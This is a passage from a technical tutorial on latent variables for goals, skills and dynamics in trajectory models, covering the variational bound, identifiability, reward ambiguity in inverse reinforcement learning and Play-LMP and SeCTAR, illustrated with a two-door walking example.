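# Latent variables for goals, skills and dynamics in models of trajectories: what they capture and how to check it

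## What a latent variable for a whole trajectory is

A trajectory records what an agent observed and did, in order, during one episode of behaviour. Examples include the log of a car's drive across town and a recording of a robot arm opening a drawer. Researchers often model trajectories by fitting a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed so far. A sequence model is more general and predicts each element of a sequence from the ones before it. When the sequence is a trajectory, the model's predictions of the actions amount to a policy.

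Two car trajectories can differ for reasons that the data don't record, such as the driver's destination or the wear on the brakes. A latent variable lets a model represent such reasons. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) defines latent variables as variables that are part of the model but are not observed, and so are not in the dataset. A trajectory latent, written z, keeps one value over a whole trajectory, or a long stretch of it, and the model's predictions depend on it throughout. A latent action covers only a single transition between two observations. Depending on the application, researchers call z a goal, a skill, a plan, a style or a description of the environment's dynamics.

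### The two-door example

Suppose demonstrators cross a room in ten steps. They all walk straight ahead for the first four. At step five, half turn left towards a red door and half turn right towards a blue one, and they then continue to their doors without further variation. The recording contains their positions and movements, but no label for the door each demonstrator was heading for.

The choice of door is one bit of information, or log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The history contains none of this information until the fifth action, which reveals all of it.

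A sequence model with no latent variable can fit these data perfectly. It gives "straight ahead" a probability of 1 for the first four steps, each turn a probability of one half at step five, and a single action a probability of 1 at every later step. A model with a trajectory latent can also fit them perfectly. It draws z once, before the first step, and z then determines every action. Over many runs, the two models produce the same trajectories in the same proportions, and they differ only in where the randomness enters.

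Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, draws the same contrast for text. A standard Transformer trained on favourable and hostile film reviews makes no choice beyond its choice of words, so the verdict is only implicit in the word probabilities. Fleuret's argument for adding latent variables is that doing without them can make prediction needlessly complicated. Take a hidden coin flip and a string of symbols, each of which copies the coin except for an error one time in ten. If the coin shows 1 and the model has that value, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is always 0.9. Without it, the model has to estimate the coin from a running count: the chance of a 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.82 after a single 1 and to 0.89 after two. Such estimates take up capacity, and a few odd symbols early on can throw them off. (Fleuret's own model draws a fresh code for every token, so it has no trajectory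 latent in the strict sense.)

Seen this way, a sequence model without z may still do the work of one with z. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, point out that when latent variables govern a sequence, predicting from the history is the same as Bayesian prediction. Writing $h_t$ for the history up to step t and $a_t$ for the action there,

$$p(a_t\mid h_t)=\int \pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\,p(z\mid h_t)\,dz .$$

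The policy π for each value of z is weighted by the probability of that value given the history. With two doors, each weight is one half until the turn. After the turn, one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

### The general model

For demonstrations without a latent variable, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ as the probability of the initial state multiplied, at every step, by a policy term and a transition term. The policy term is the probability of the action, and the transition term is the probability of the state that follows. Adding a trajectory latent gives

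$$p(\tau)=\int p(z)\,p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\,dz .$$

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before seeing the trajectory, and the integral averages over all possible values of z. If z is discrete, the integral becomes a sum. For a walk to the red door, the value "red" contributes ½ × 1 and the value "blue" contributes ½ × 0, so the walk has probability one half. z is a trajectory latent because all T steps share a single draw of it. The formula also assumes that the starting state does not depend on z. If people bound for the red door tended to start further to the left, $p(s_1)$ would become $p(s_1 \mid z)$, and the starting state would already give some information about z.

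When z enters the policy terms, it changes what the agent does in a given situation but not how the world responds to its actions. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, give the policy a "latent intention" that selects one of several behaviours, and leave the transition terms unchanged. In one of their tests, a simulated arm reaches for either of two targets. Such a variable can represent a goal or a skill, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A goal is an outcome the agent tries to bring about, and it stays the same when the route must change. A skill is a reusable way of acting over many steps, which may end in different places from different starts.

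When z enters the transition terms, it changes the effect of an action, so it represents the dynamics. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) addresses this case, with examples such as the length of a bat, the amount of liquid in a cup and the handling of an unfamiliar car. The hidden parameter takes a value from a prior when a task begins and keeps it until the next task. Given that value, the next state depends only on the current state and action. One test problem is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, with poles of different mass and length. These differences change the motion but not the best policy, because the cart should always move in the direction the pole is falling. A variable can therefore matter a great deal for predicting states but hardly at all for predicting actions.

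A latent variable can also affect both the actions in a trajectory and their outcomes. Ortega and colleagues describe two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. The hidden arrangement determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside it. Someone watching can therefore infer the arrangement from the expert's choice before seeing what is in the box. This works only because the expert knows the arrangement, so a model that picks a box at random learns nothing about where the prize is from its own pick.

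Neural-network versions with z in the policy were developed within about two years. Hausman and colleagues published their work on latent intentions in 2017. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) trained an imitator with a code that stays constant during each run. *Self-Consistent Trajectory Autoencoder* (Co-Reyes, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compressed whole sequences of states into z and reconstructed them from it. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) inferred "latent plans" from recordings of people moving a simulated robot, guided by their own curiosity.

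### Divergence and information

Fitting and judging these models takes two quantities from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

E is the average over values of z drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If p gives each door probability one half, a distribution that puts all its probability on red has a divergence of 0.693 nats from p, and one that puts 0.9 on red has a divergence of 0.368 nats.

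Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, averaged over their joint distribution:

$$I(\tau;z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau,z)}{p(\tau)\,p(z)}\right].$$

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) describes the two extremes of the mutual information between z and the data. It is zero when z is independent of the data, and it equals the data's entropy when z is an exact copy, though such a copy achieves nothing useful. A z that records the door has 0.693 nats of mutual information with the full ten-step walk and none with the first four steps.

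### The variational lower bound

Ideally, we would fit the model by maximising log p(τ) over the recorded trajectories. With two doors, p(τ) is a sum of two terms. When z is a vector of real numbers that passes through a neural network, p(τ) is an integral that generally has no exact solution. The posterior p(z | τ), the distribution of z given the trajectory, generally can't be computed exactly either because, as Kingma and Welling explain, we could use it to compute p(τ), and vice versa.

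A second network, the encoder q(z | τ), avoids this problem. It takes a trajectory and outputs an approximation to the posterior, typically the means and variances of a Gaussian. The decoder, which produces actions or states from z and what has happened so far, supplies p(τ | z). The encoder usually takes the whole trajectory as input, including the future. Fleuret explains that z may have effects far along the sequence, so inferring it properly can require all of the sequence. An encoder restricted to the first four steps of the walk could not determine the door. During training, the decoder at step three therefore uses a z computed partly from step five.

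When the trained model generates behaviour, there is no future to encode, so z comes from the prior. The prior can be a fixed distribution or depend on the model's inputs. Lynch and colleagues train a network that proposes plans from the current state and the desired final state. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a system trained partly on Minecraft recordings, computes the prior from the first observation.

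The training objective follows in a few lines, here in Kingma and Welling's derivation with a trajectory as the data. Since log p(τ) does not depend on z, averaging it over the encoder's distribution q leaves it unchanged. Replacing p(τ) by p(τ, z) / p(z | τ), then multiplying and dividing by q(z | τ), gives

$$\log p(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau,z)}{q(z\mid\tau)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid\tau)\big).$$

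The last term contains the unknown posterior, so nobody can compute it, but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves something that cannot exceed log p(τ). Writing p(τ, z) as p(τ | z) p(z) then separates the remainder into two parts:

$$\log p(\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\tau\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

This is the variational lower bound, or evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is less than log p(τ) by exactly the dropped term, so the bound tightens as the encoder approaches the true posterior.

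The first part measures reconstruction, i.e. how probable the decoder makes the recorded trajectory given the z that the encoder inferred. By the factorisation above, log p(τ | z) is a sum over steps of log policy terms and log transition terms. If z enters only the policy, the transition terms do not depend on it, so only the prediction of the recorded actions matters for z. Imitation learning can therefore do without a model of the environment. On its own, this part would favour storing all the information about the trajectory in z. Fleuret notes that at the limit the encoder could copy the entire sequence into z, and the decoder would then score perfectly in training but be useless without the encoder.

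The second part, the KL term, rewards an encoder whose output stays close to the prior, and so it limits what z carries. Datres and colleagues use an identity that shows what it charges for. They state it for actions given an observation; for whole trajectories with a fixed prior it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(\tau;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

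where q(z) is the encoder's output averaged over the dataset. One component is information about the trajectory. The other is a mismatch between the values of z that the encoder produces overall and those that the prior will supply later. An encoder that outputs "red" for every walk incurs a KL cost of 0.693 nats each time and conveys nothing, because the whole cost is mismatch. A large KL term is thus no proof of an informative z. In the other direction there is a firm result: Datres and colleagues prove that recovering K equally likely behaviours without error takes at least log K nats. A decoder that always reproduces the right turn from z needs the full 0.693.

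### What the objective leaves open

The bound is easy to compute for several models in the two-door example. Let the encoder assign probability r to the correct door and the decoder choose its turn with matching confidence. The losses per walk, in nats, are as follows.

| Probability r on the correct door | Loss from predicting the turn | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (z carries nothing) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
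| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (z records the door) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Every nat that z removes from the prediction loss is added back by the KL term. Alemi and colleagues show that this holds generally for sufficiently flexible models. The likelihood depends on the distribution of the data and not on the joint distribution of data and z, so it does not measure the quality of the representation. They confirmed this on synthetic data generated from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations. A model trained on the ordinary bound matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its z carried only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to use 0.5 nats, z carried 0.4999 and the model recovered two clusters close to the true ones, but they had to know in advance how much information z should carry. Real networks have limited capacity,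 so one solution usually scores better than the others, but Alemi and colleagues warn that which one does is sensitive to the architecture. When the decoder ignores z, as in the top row, this is called posterior collapse.

Cai and colleagues find the same ambiguity in models of behaviour. Latents with similar values of the bound can encode anything from the whole action sequence to nothing, with something like a task description in between. In their example, the reference video shows a player digging for diamonds in Minecraft. A policy whose z encodes the player's movements repeats them in a new landscape and falls into lava. If z encodes the task instead, the policy goes round the lava and reaches the diamonds.

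Even when z separates the walks perfectly, as in the bottom row of the table, training does not determine what it means. "Wants the red door" describes z no better than "turns left at step five", because in these recordings the walkers who want the red door are exactly the ones who turn left at step five. Training rewards prediction, so naming the variable makes a further claim that the loss has not tested.

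In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give each road user in recorded traffic a "behavior profile" of four numbers, which stand for the weight the agent places on safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. They start from the population average and shift it according to how the agent's one recorded trajectory scored on each count. They first subtract a baseline for the scene, because any driver on a motorway would score well on keeping to the road. They state that they do not claim to recover the agent's underlying utility. The numbers summarise one stretch of driving, and calling them a trait of the driver would take further evidence, such as a similar profile from the same person's next trip.

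## Stating what the variable should mean, and what data can settle

Anyone who calls z a goal is predicting what will happen in situations outside the recordings. For example, someone who wants the red door should still head for it from a different starting point. The claim "z is the goal" can therefore be shown to be wrong, provided the person making it says in advance what trajectories with the same z should have in common.

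The table does this for five common interpretations of z. Each cell describes walks that have the same value of z but differ in the property named in the column heading.

| Reading of z | Different start | Doors swapped | Slippery floor | Different walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: reach the red door | New route, same door | Walker turns towards the red door, wherever it is | Walker adjusts their steps, and may still fail | Same door, perhaps with another gait |
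| Skill: turn left at step five | Same turn, new end point | Left turn, now to the blue door | Same way of moving, perhaps a new path | Same turn |
| Dynamics: how well the floor grips | Steps have the same effect | Steps have the same effect | z must take a new value | Steps have the same effect |
| Demonstrator: who is walking | Same person's habits | Same person, who may pick either door | Same person | z must take a new value |
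| Outcome achieved: red door reached | Walk ends at the red door | Walk ends at the red door | Walk ends at the red door, if only by a lucky slide | Walk ends at the red door |

Some of these readings are hard to separate. A goal differs from an outcome only when an attempt fails. For example, a walker who heads for the red door but slides into the blue one has red as the goal and blue as the outcome. If every recorded attempt succeeds, the recordings can't separate the two. They also can't separate goal from demonstrator if there are two walkers and each only ever goes to its own door.

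The two-door recordings fit "go to the red door" and "turn left" equally well, and ten thousand more walks in the same room would not show which is right. The two readings predict different turns only when someone swaps the doors' colours, because a walker who wants the red door then turns right.

But if half the walkers want each door, counting turns in the swapped room can't distinguish a goal from a habit. Half will turn left before the swap and half after it, just as they would if half simply had a habit of turning left. The comparison then needs the same z before and after the swap, which means either one person walking twice with the same purpose or a trained model with z set by hand. Counts are enough if the shares are unequal. If 70% of walkers went left to the red door, the goal reading predicts 70% right turns after the swap, while the skill reading predicts 70% left turns.

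### Identifiability and the rotation ambiguity

A quantity is identifiable if no two values of it produce the same distribution of data. The definition assumes unlimited data, so more recordings of the same kind cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. In practice, people prove identifiability up to a stated ambiguity. The mildest ambiguity is relabelling. For example, the walks are the same whether a model codes the doors as 0 and 1 or as 1 and 0. With K values of z there are K! equivalent labellings, and two training runs may well settle on different ones.

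Continuous latents have a larger ambiguity, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let z have a standard normal prior, and let U be a rotation matrix, so that $U^{\top}U=I$. Build a second model that rotates z and has a decoder that undoes the rotation before doing anything else: $p'(\tau\mid z)=p(\tau\mid U^{\top}z)$. Substituting $w=U^{\top}z$ gives

$$p'(\tau)=\int p(\tau\mid U^{\top}z)\,\mathcal N(z;0,I)\,dz=\int p(\tau\mid w)\,\mathcal N(Uw;0,I)\,dw=\int p(\tau\mid w)\,\mathcal N(w;0,I)\,dw=p(\tau).$$

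The substitution introduces no extra factor because rotations preserve volume. The density is unchanged because it depends only on the length of its argument, which rotations also preserve. The two models therefore assign the same probability to every trajectory. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) extends the argument to training, where the variational lower bound stays the same if the encoder's output rotates too.

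Suppose z has two coordinates, and in one fitted model the first sets the door and the second sets the walking pace. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives another model that fits exactly as well, but in which each coordinate mixes door and pace. The fit therefore doesn't support a claim such as "coordinate 1 is the goal". The weaker claim that some weighted sum of the coordinates reveals the door remains true after the rotation, with different weights.

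Even the weaker claim fails under other maps. One such map rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This swirl also preserves areas and the normal density, so the distribution of walks stays the same, but a straight boundary between "red" and "blue" becomes a spiral that no weighted sum can reproduce. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that whenever z has more than one dimension and its coordinates are independent under the prior, infinitely many models with entangled coordinates share the same data distribution. A method that uses only the data can't recover the right coordinates for all of these models, but it can still succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

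One such preference comes with the usual Gaussian encoder, which outputs a separate variance for each coordinate. Rotating its output would generally create correlations between coordinates, which this encoder can't express. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) explains that when all the variances differ, only rotations that reorder the coordinates remain possible. The distribution of trajectories is still the same for every rotation, so this preference reflects the choice of encoder and is not evidence about the walkers.

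Observing an additional variable is a better remedy. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that models are unidentifiable if their prior doesn't depend on any observed variable, and gives identifiable alternatives that use an additional one. For a time series, this variable can simply be the time index or the history.

### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

Suppose the trajectories are already grouped, and we want to know the agent's goal in each group. A goal is usually represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition. The agent tries to make the discounted sum of these numbers large. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

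In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstrator. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favors rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

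Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large the set is, assuming unlimited data. One way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and set

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the start and not on anything the agent does. Another way is to shift reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same.

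If the agent is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often but not always, its policy determines the reward up to these two changes. The policy of a perfectly optimal agent determines less about the reward. For example, if a walker goes to the blue door one time in ten, we learn something about how strongly they prefer the red one, but if they always choose red, we learn only that they prefer it.

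Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the reward will be used in the same environment, because the candidate rewards recommend the same behaviour there. Under changed dynamics the position is much worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour can take any average value at all. The two-door room shows why. One reward pays for reaching the red door, and the other pays for turning left:

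| Transition at the turn | Pays for the red door | Pays for turning left | Possible in the recorded room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to red | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Right, to blue | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Left, to blue | 0 | 1 | No |
| Right, to red | 1 | 0 | No |

The rewards differ only on transitions that never happen in the recorded room but do happen when the doors are swapped. The theorem assumes that reward can depend on the state an action leads to. A modeller could instead require reward to depend only on the door reached, which would rule out "turn left" by assumption rather than evidence.

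Demonstrations from several environments narrow the set of possible rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a two-environment example where demonstrations from the first leave an ambiguity that causes failures in the second, while demonstrations from the second yield a reward that works in both. The paper finds similar differences across 200 randomly sampled layouts. Which environments the demonstrations come from can thus matter more than how many demonstrations there are. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a method that first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics will reduce the remaining uncertainty. The method needed significantly fewer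 demonstrations in their experiments, and the rate in their guarantee on the amount of data doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

Behaviour also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that maximises a known score and has correctly learned what each of its decisions does in the training environment. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the score. The paper constructs two internal models that agree exactly about both treatments in training. When a second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, the treatments' expected scores are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. An observer who knows the goal and has unlimited training data still can't say which treatment the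 system will choose. The paper also derives exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. This is easier if the imposed change, such as the fixed blood pressure level, matches a situation that was already common in training.

The same problem affects the colour swap. A walker who wants the red door but hasn't noticed the swap will turn left, so a left turn counts against the goal reading only if the walker could see the colours in time.

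*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing the agent in more environments doesn't resolve. The paper splits an agent into a reward and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into a policy. If nothing is known about the planner, any reward fits any policy, since some planner maps that reward to that policy. A walker who goes to the red door may want it and plan well, or may hate it and have a planner that picks the worst option. Either walker would still go to the red door after every colour swap, so the swaps can't distinguish the two explanations.

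Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse explanation, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some degenerate pairs are among the simplest, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one can make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but only qualitatively, that the explanation people would accept is complicated. They acknowledge that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone.

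Prediction doesn't require telling the perverse walker from the sensible one, because the two behave identically in every room. The difference matters for helping the walker or judging how well they did. A claim that z is a goal should therefore include an assumption about the agent's competence, for instance that walkers usually get what they are trying for.

### Conditions under which recovery works

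Some recovery theorems concern latent actions, which cover a single transition, rather than trajectory latents. (There is also a theorem for contrastive successor features, a method for learning skills by acting.) Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, studies a way of learning actions from video without action labels. An encoder takes two consecutive observations and outputs a code. A decoder predicts the later observation from the earlier one and the code. Ideally, each true action would have its own code, the same in every situation.

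Good prediction alone doesn't guarantee any of this. If the code can be anything, the encoder can copy the next observation into it and the decoder can copy it out, which gives perfect predictions and a useless code. If the demonstrator's action follows entirely from the observation, the decoder can predict the next observation without using the code. The code's meaning can also change with the situation, so that code 1 stands for "left" in one place and "right" in another.

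Lachapelle excludes these solutions with conditions on the model and the data. The model has a finite set of codes, at least as many as there are actions. Its encoder and decoder vary continuously with the observations, and training penalises randomness in the encoder. In the data, each action's effect is deterministic and varies continuously with the observation, and different actions always have different effects. Under these conditions, the code is a deterministic function of the observation and action. If the observations in which demonstrators take a given action also form one connected region, that action has the same code throughout the region. If the regions for every pair of actions also meet, different actions get different codes. Lachapelle suggests that this helps explain why discrete codes work well in practice.

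When the world is itself random, it can also be impossible to tell from the data whether an action or chance caused a change. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that changes channel. The television may be faulty, or someone off screen may have the remote control, and the video is consistent with both. Similarly, suppose two next observations each occur half the time. Two equally frequent actions could produce this if each always led to a different observation, or if one action gave the two observations probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and the other gave them ¼ and ¾.

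Schur's solution is to record who the demonstrator was. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only by acting, then actions must explain the difference. For demonstrator e, observation o and next observation o′,

$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_{a}p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o).$$

The actions have the same effects for everyone, and only the proportions π differ between people. In the numerical example, if a viewer gets the first result 90% of the time, the ¾ and ¼ version must be wrong, because no mixture of those actions can produce that result more than ¾ of the time.

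Schur proves that the effects and the proportions can be recovered, up to a relabelling of the actions, by choosing the decomposition with the least spread-out effects among all those that fit. The theorem assumes that the number of actions is known, that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, that no action's effect is a mixture of the others', and that the demonstrators differ enough. This last assumption, called "sufficiently scattered", is demanding. With only two actions, it requires one demonstrator who always takes the first and another who always takes the second.

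Schur shows that the relabelling is the same for every observation if the space of observations is connected and the actions' effects remain distinct and change continuously across it. A few labelled actions are then enough to match each learned label to its action. If the space has separate pieces, each piece needs its own labelled actions.

Neither theorem directly covers trajectory latents, but much of the reasoning still applies. Copying can occur here too, and so can an ignored z if the starting position already determines the door. The meaning of z can change from room to room if the recordings contain no rooms in between. Schur's formula also applies to whole trajectories, with the walk replacing the next observation and z replacing the action. The assumption that identity matters only through the action then becomes much stronger, because two people with the same z must walk in the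 same way, apart from chance. Personal differences in gait would violate it.

Unlike a latent action, a trajectory latent influences many steps, which can help identify it from data. Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2023), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees*, study data in which each trajectory follows one of L hidden sets of transition probabilities. Pairs of successive states can't identify the mixture, since a single averaged set of probabilities fits them equally well. Three successive states can, because the first move gives evidence about the hidden label and the label affects the second move. Building on work by Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii from 2016, Spaeh and Tsourakakis prove that the mixture can be recovered exactly from the distribution of such triples, under conditions that include at least 2L states and enough connections between states within each chain.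 *Mixture of hidden Markov models for accelerometer data* (2019) contains a similar result for noisier data. Single time points don't identify the model, but long enough sequences generally do, up to relabelling.

*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) adds actions, so the hidden label is a dynamics variable. For any two labels, the method requires some state–action pair that occurs often enough under both and leads to measurably different next states. The trajectories must also be long enough for the influence of the starting state to fade. With enough such trajectories, the method recovers every label exactly, up to renaming. On a mixture of two simulated grid worlds, it labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2% for expectation–maximisation, a standard method, started from random guesses.

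Kausik and colleagues point out that no method can separate two labels if the recorded behaviour doesn't differ between them. This would happen if the two-door recordings stopped at step four.

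## Fitting the variable to recorded trajectories

A fitted z may not capture a difference between walkers even when the recordings do. Whether it does depends on what the encoder and decoder receive as input, how long z stays fixed, whether z is continuous or discrete, and where any labels enter. As a rule of thumb for most of these design choices, z tends to hold what the decoder needs for its predictions and cannot get from its other inputs.

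### What is left for z to carry

Write c for anything the decoder receives besides z and the history, such as a picture of the final state or a written instruction. If the decoder is flexible enough to fit the data exactly, z reduces its loss on the actions by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(a_t;z\mid h_t,c).$$

Each term is the information z adds about an action beyond what the history and c provide. A term is zero whenever the history and c alone determine the action.

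In the two-door example, z can supply information only at step five, when the walker turns. It can supply 0.693 nats if the builder withholds the final state from the decoder. If the decoder receives a picture of the walker standing at the red door, the picture already determines the turn, so z adds no information.

A builder can also withhold the history from the decoder, so that it has only z and the starting point. Suppose the recordings store each movement as a direction in the room, so that all six movements from step five to step ten depend on the door. If z contains no information about the door, the decoder can do no better than give each of the two possible directions probability one half at each of these steps, which adds 6 × 0.693 = 4.159 nats to the loss. The table compares the three cases, with a fixed prior that gives each door probability one half.

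| Decoder's inputs besides z | Total loss if z carries nothing | Total loss if z records the door | Better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.693 | 0.693 | Neither |
| History and final state | 0 | 0.693 | Empty z |
| Starting point only | 4.159 | 0.693 | z records the door |

The 0.693 in the third column is the KL term. Multiplying that term by a weight β breaks the tie in the top row. Any β below 1 favours recording the door in z, and any β above 1 favours an empty z. A less flexible decoder also breaks the tie. Without z, a decoder that can only output a single Gaussian over steering angles has to cover both turns with one broad bump centred between the doors. Recording the door in z then lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the KL term.

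The prior's inputs also affect what z records. If the prior receives the final state, it can predict the door, so recording the door in z doesn't change the training loss. As a result, z may contain information about the door that the decoder never uses.

Now suppose that half the walkers heading for each door take the turn wide and half take it tight. If the model isn't given the final state, z can usefully encode both the door and the width of the turn, a total of 1.386 nats. Giving the model the final state tells it the door, which leaves only the width for z to encode. The same recordings can therefore yield a z that encodes the goal in one model and the manner of reaching it in another.

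### Latent plans from play

Lynch and colleagues chose to supply the final state. Their recordings show people operating a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. They assume that a person at play pictures a state to bring about, such as a ball in a cup, and then picks one of several ways to get there: placing the ball, tossing it or bouncing it. In their model, Play-LMP, z should stand for the way. Training repeats five steps:

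1. Cut a random window of 32 time steps, about one second, from the recording, and treat its last state as the goal.
2. Feed the whole window to the *plan recognition* network. This is the encoder, and it outputs a Gaussian over z.
3. Feed only the first and last states to the *plan proposal* network. This is the prior, and it outputs another Gaussian over z.
4. Draw z from the recognition network's Gaussian. The *policy* network, which is the decoder, receives z, the current state and the last state, and outputs a distribution over the action at each step.
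5. Adjust all the networks to reduce the loss below, where κ is the window length, $s_c$ the first state and $s_g$ the last.

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,s_g,z)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_c,s_g)\big)$$

When the model is used, the user provides a picture of the desired end state, and z is sampled from the proposal network given that picture. The policy uses each sample for 32 steps before switching to a new one.

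The policy already receives the end state, so z only has to encode how the arm gets there. Consistent with this, Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that a user who can specify only an end state can't tell the robot to open the drawer slowly. Although z can encode speed, the proposal network selects z using only the start and end states. In principle, a user could instead give the recognition network a slow demonstration, but Lynch and colleagues left that for later work.

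The "goal" in this model is also artificial. A window cut at random may end with the hand halfway to the drawer, and training treats that position as what the person wanted. An aim that takes ten seconds to achieve spans about ten windows, so no single z represents all of it.

One Play-LMP policy, given object positions instead of images, succeeded in 85.5% of trials on 18 tasks. Eighteen policies, each trained on 100 expert demonstrations of one task, averaged 70.3%. This comparison mixes the benefit of the plan z with that of play data, which covered about four times as much of the range of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of the same length. A better test of z keeps the play data and the end state and removes only the plan. Lynch and colleagues report that removing it made performance consistently worse.

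Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) made a similar comparison in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, using a benchmark where a simulated arm follows written instructions. A model derived from Play-LMP completed five instructions in a row in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% for a model without a plan variable.

Neither result shows what z represents. When Lynch and colleagues plotted z for many windows, drawer movements fell in some regions and button presses in others, although training used no task labels. This grouping doesn't establish that z selects the task, because the policy can already infer from the end state which object should move. The proposal network can predict that part of z, so encoding it doesn't increase the training loss, and z may hold a copy of this information that the policy ignores. The grouping may also arise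 because ways of opening a drawer differ from ways of pressing a button. To find out whether z selects the task, one would have to change z while holding the end state fixed.

Two details of the loss affect how well the plans work. Both networks output a single Gaussian, so if two ways of reaching the goal lie far apart in the space of plans, the proposal network's Gaussian has to cover both and the region between them, where a sampled plan may match neither. Lynch and colleagues also found that a β below 1 was enough to avoid posterior collapse, but their loss averages the action term over 32 steps, so the β that reproduces the variational bound is 1/32. Readers can't compare values of β between papers without checking such conventions.

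### What the encoder receives

z can't hold information that is missing from the encoder's input. The encoder in Co-Reyes and colleagues' model, SeCTAR, receives the states of a trajectory but not the actions. The model has two decoders. A state decoder predicts the sequence of states from z and the starting state, and a policy decoder takes z and the current state and acts in the environment. Training rewards the policy decoder for visiting states to which the state decoder gives a high probability, so that the two agree on what each z leads to.

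The state decoder resembles the case in the bottom row of the table above. It receives neither the recorded history nor the final state, so z has to encode the whole route, including its end point. Co-Reyes and colleagues use this for planning. They draw many sequences of z values, predict the states each would produce, and compute the reward. The robot then follows the first z of the best sequence for a fixed number of steps and plans again. On a task of carrying four blocks to their places in order, this worked, while the other methods they tried made no meaningful progress. With Play-LMP's decoder, z alone would not be enough for such predictions, because the user supplies the end point.

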